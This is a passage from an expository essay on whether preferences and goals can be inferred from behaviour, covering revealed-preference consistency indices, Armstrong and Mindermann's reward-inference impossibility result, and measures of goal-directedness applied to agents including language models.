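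Other measures express the misfit in money, so we can't apply them to our dataset, which has no prices. Sydney Afriat's 1973 efficiency index, for example, uses purchases. A purchase normally shows that the shopper liked the chosen basket at least as much as any other they could have afforded. Afriat relaxes this by considering only the baskets that would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the purchases fit a single utility function.

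The shopper in Aguiar and colleagues' example spent $22 on each of three baskets when the next basket in the cycle would have cost $13. The cycle disappears once e falls to 13/22, so the index is about 0.59.

The money pump index, which Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced in 2011, measures how much a trader could gain from the same shopper. At each set of prices, the trader buys the next basket for $13 and sells the basket the shopper wants to them for $22. After three rounds, the trader has sold every basket they bought and made $27, which is 41% of the $66 the shopper spent.

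Here the two measures give the same loss, since 0.59 is 1 − 0.41, but they often differ. If two of the three cheaper baskets had cost $20, removing either comparison would break the cycle, so Afriat's index would rise to 20/22, or 0.91. The trader could still make $13, about 20% of the shopper's spending.

Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, applied methods in this tradition to barcode scans of what 1,664 Danish households bought in 2015. On average, the households seemed to waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets by failing to follow their own preferences. This figure relies on the assumption that each household had the same preferences all year. A family that wants soup in January and ice cream in July can look inconsistent without wasting anything. The data also recorded a price only when the household bought the product, so 98% of the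 prices were missing.

### As-if and mental readings

We can calculate all of these measures without knowing how anyone decides. That is enough for formalists, who hold only that agents choose as if they maximised utility, but not for psychological realists, who take utility to be something in the agent's mind.

Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's don't justify moving from the first reading to the second. In his example, if someone's preferences fit expected utility theory with probabilities from 0 to 1, they also fit a theory in which degrees of belief run from 1 to 10 and combine with utilities by a different rule. We can't determine from the person's preferences which theory describes their mind.

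The same trick works for utilities. The sister's were 1 for home, 0.6 for Rome and 0 for the mountains. We could instead give home 10, Rome about 4 and the mountains 1, and evaluate a lottery by raising each number to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. An even chance of home or the mountains then has a value of

10^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 3.2

which is less than Rome's 4, so she still prefers Rome. The two accounts agree about every lottery, because each new number is 10 to the power of the old one. But Rome is 60% of the way from the mountains to home on the old scale and only a third of the way on the new one. If the 60% is a fact about her mind, we need evidence for it besides her preferences.

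Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011) went further and argued that we cannot use representation theorems either to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are or to justify the rule that we should maximise expected utility.

Franz Dietrich and Christian List defended the mental reading in 2016 without relying on such theorems. They argued that economists who identify preferences with choices confuse the evidence for a theory with its subject. Physicists learn about electrons from visible traces but don't define electrons as traces. Economists can likewise treat preferences as mental states and choices as evidence of them. It is therefore reasonable to look for utilities in the mind, though we may not find any.

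Crawford and Pless think they have found some support for the mental reading. In their data, people who reported stress or anxiety made more consistent purchases than others in similar material circumstances. They argue that the inconsistencies wouldn't be related to people's emotions if they were only an artefact of the data. They conclude that economic theory captures something real about behaviour and is more than a useful fiction. The correlation does suggest that their measure reflects something about people. But Crawford and Pless also suggest that worried shoppers may pay more attention to prices. Someone can do that without having a utility for every basket.

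### The goal an agent pursues most intelligently

In the 2014 LessWrong discussion about resolving people's conflicting preferences, the participant who believed in hidden utility functions suggested how to define them. Let I(A, U) be the intelligence of an agent A, measured by how well it does according to a utility function U. The agent's own utility function is the U that maximises the probability that

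I(A, U) > I(R, U)

for a randomly selected agent R. In other words, an agent's goal is whatever it is most exceptionally good at achieving. The participant offered this as a direction for research and not as a finished formula.

A relative measure like this seems necessary. As *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* points out, we shouldn't call a machine that makes paperclips unintelligent just because it doesn't make many staples. The comparison with random agents also excludes a function that gives every outcome the same utility, because no agent can do better than another on it.

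The participant's example was the chess program that sometimes follows crude rules, such as giving check whenever it can. Few random programs would win as often, so winning is a good candidate for its goal. But if it wins more games than 99.9% of random programs and gives more checks than 99.99% of them, the definition implies that its goal is to give check, even though that is just a bad habit.

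A simple version of the definition counts the menus on which Maurice gets the best available option. Suppose again that he picks Rome when all three destinations are available. If his true ranking is Rome, mountains, home, he gets the best option on three of the four menus, and a random chooser does worse 75% of the time. No other utility function on the three destinations gives a higher percentage. By this definition, he wants Rome most, and his choice of home over Rome is a mistake.

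But this answer depends on a single choice. If he had picked home or the mountains from all three, the same calculation would have put that option first. So the calculation gives us no independent reason to think he is wrong about finding Rome boring.

A menu-tagged function would do better still. It ranks Maurice's choice best on all four menus, and a random chooser does worse 23 times out of 24. The participant answered a similar objection by saying that his utility functions apply to possible universes, not to choices, and that there is no trivial way to construct one that makes a given agent look highly intelligent. This answer isn't enough, because a full description of a universe includes which menus Maurice faced and what he picked. The participant also acknowledged that simple utility functions might need extra weight, which seems more promising.

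*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes a related "degeneracy problem". For some odd utility functions, the best possible agent is very simple and doesn't model the world or do anything else we associate with intelligence. The post proposes a new measure of intelligence but says the measure doesn't solve this problem.

### Separating goals from errors

Giving extra weight to simplicity may not be enough either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer wants to divide this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases.

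They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. We can always pair the reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Maurice's choices, for instance, fit all of these accounts:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Home most, then Rome, then the mountains | He picks what he wants more, but pride makes him choose the mountains over home |
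| Nothing in particular | He follows a fixed list of choices |
| To make exactly the choices he makes (1 for each, 0 for any other) | He always picks the best option |
| To avoid exactly the choices he makes (−1 for each, 0 for any other) | He always picks the worst option |

The last three are contrived, but we can't exclude them by preferring simpler accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. A few more lines of code turn any such program into one that calculates the person's behaviour, so no pair can have a much shorter program than the behaviour does. The contrived accounts need little more than a program for the behaviour, so they are close to the shortest possible.

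We can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite either. A person who wants to live and plans well behaves exactly like one who wants to die and plans as badly as possible. The two accounts differ only by a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in front of the planner.

The argument also needs sensible accounts to be more complicated than contrived ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning has to specify the size of every such bias, which takes a lot of information. Behaviour alone doesn't supply this information, because people disagree about what counts as a bias, including in Allais's choices. The results also assume a reasonable programming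 language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

Regret is the difference between the best possible result and the result someone gets. Without assumptions about the planner, we can't rule out that acting on an inferred reward function leads to at least half of the greatest possible regret.

Armstrong and Mindermann allow that we can sometimes know what people want. They note that people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, and infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. One candidate is that people usually tell the truth about what they want. Maurice's complaint that sightseeing is boring is itself behaviour, and it is evidence about his goals only if we assume that he means it.

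We need such an assumption for the chess program too. It wins more often when we give it more time to think, but this is evidence that it is trying to win only if we assume that thinking longer brings an agent closer to its goals. A program that wanted to lose and planned perversely would also win more often if more time made its planning more perverse. The assumption is easy to accept, but we can't derive it from the moves. The proposal to attribute the goal that an agent pursues most intelligently also depends on an assumption, that agents are good at getting what they want. This works badly for people with systematic biases, because we would take a predictable mistake as a sign that the person wanted the result.

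### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Later work has tried to measure how goal-directed a system is, not just to identify its goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure works as follows:

1. Choose a utility function that the system might be pursuing.
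2. For each level of success it could achieve, work out the most random behaviour that achieves that level on average.
3. Find the level at which this behaviour best predicts what the system does.
4. Compare the average logarithm of the predicted probabilities with what random guessing would give.

In their example, a mouse runs towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction for a cheese-seeking mouse is also 80%, so the score is

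0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always ran towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for a choice between two directions. A mouse that always ran away would also score 0.69, because the measure detects whether the result is an accident, not whether the mouse likes it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving the mouse that runs away a negative score could fix this.

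When we don't know the utility function, we can take the highest score of any function on a chosen set of outcomes. Suppose Maurice and his sister each face the three pairs of destinations equally often, and each always makes the same choice from a given pair. For functions on the three destinations, the sister scores 0.69. Maurice scores 0, because he chooses each destination over one alternative and rejects it for the other, so no set of utilities predicts his choices better than guessing. The agent with 300 choices scores 0.013. If we tag each outcome with its menu, Maurice's score rises to 0.69 and that agent's to 0.098.

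MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem, noting that any system without randomness gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions if we allow enough utility functions. They address it by choosing outcomes that don't include the system's actions, and they mention penalising complicated functions as an alternative. Their approach still allows some tags. If a system receives an instruction, its goal-directedness may be fully visible only when we include the instruction in the outcome. For example, a taxi driver who goes wherever passengers ask would look aimless if we recorded only the destinations.

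Their experiments show that a utility function can score highly without being the agent's true goal. They calculated the best possible behaviour for an agent that had to reach a goal region on a small grid while avoiding a cliff, using goal regions of different sizes. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because a larger region is easier to reach by accident. The score for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true one.

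Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this kind of problem is general. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later? We can always describe a goal in more detail, and they see no general way to tell which description is right. They also point out that in a grid with no cheese, a mouse wandering at random behaves like one looking for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure scores both mice zero, so we can't use it to tell whether either of them wants cheese.

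Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property of a system, because any measure of it only indicates how well a formal model fits. This seems too strong. Once we settle on the three destinations as the outcomes, it is an objective fact that a utility function predicts the sister's choices perfectly and Maurice's no better than chance. But we can't use the measure to check whether those are the right outcomes, so we have to describe them before we see the choices.

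If we understood how a neural network works internally, we could perhaps see which outcomes it tracks and predict what it would do in new circumstances. MacDermott and colleagues think this approach could have advantages over observing behaviour but is less practical for now. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the problem of detail remains, because someone who finds a representation of cheese in a network still has to decide whether the goal is this cheese or any cheese.

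Another approach separates goals from errors by measuring ability first. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, Tom Everitt and colleagues estimate an agent's abilities in controlled tests, work out the best it could do with them, and compare that with what it actually does. A chess program that can search only ten moves ahead is then not faulted for missing a win that takes twelve. The method assumes that agents use their full abilities in the tests. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that Everitt and colleagues found a measurable difference between goal-directedness and performance in language models.

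*Math for AI safety* (2026) treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as still to come, and sets out two starting points. One is the utility maximiser of economics, and the other is an agent that acts to make the world match a distribution representing its goals.

According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, but only under strong assumptions. The experimenter has to observe everything relevant and be free to design new situations for the agent. The agent has to maximise its utility function perfectly, including in every new situation. Maurice's sister might come close to this in her choice of holidays. Maurice doesn't maximise any function that ranks his three destinations, so offering him new menus wouldn't reveal one.
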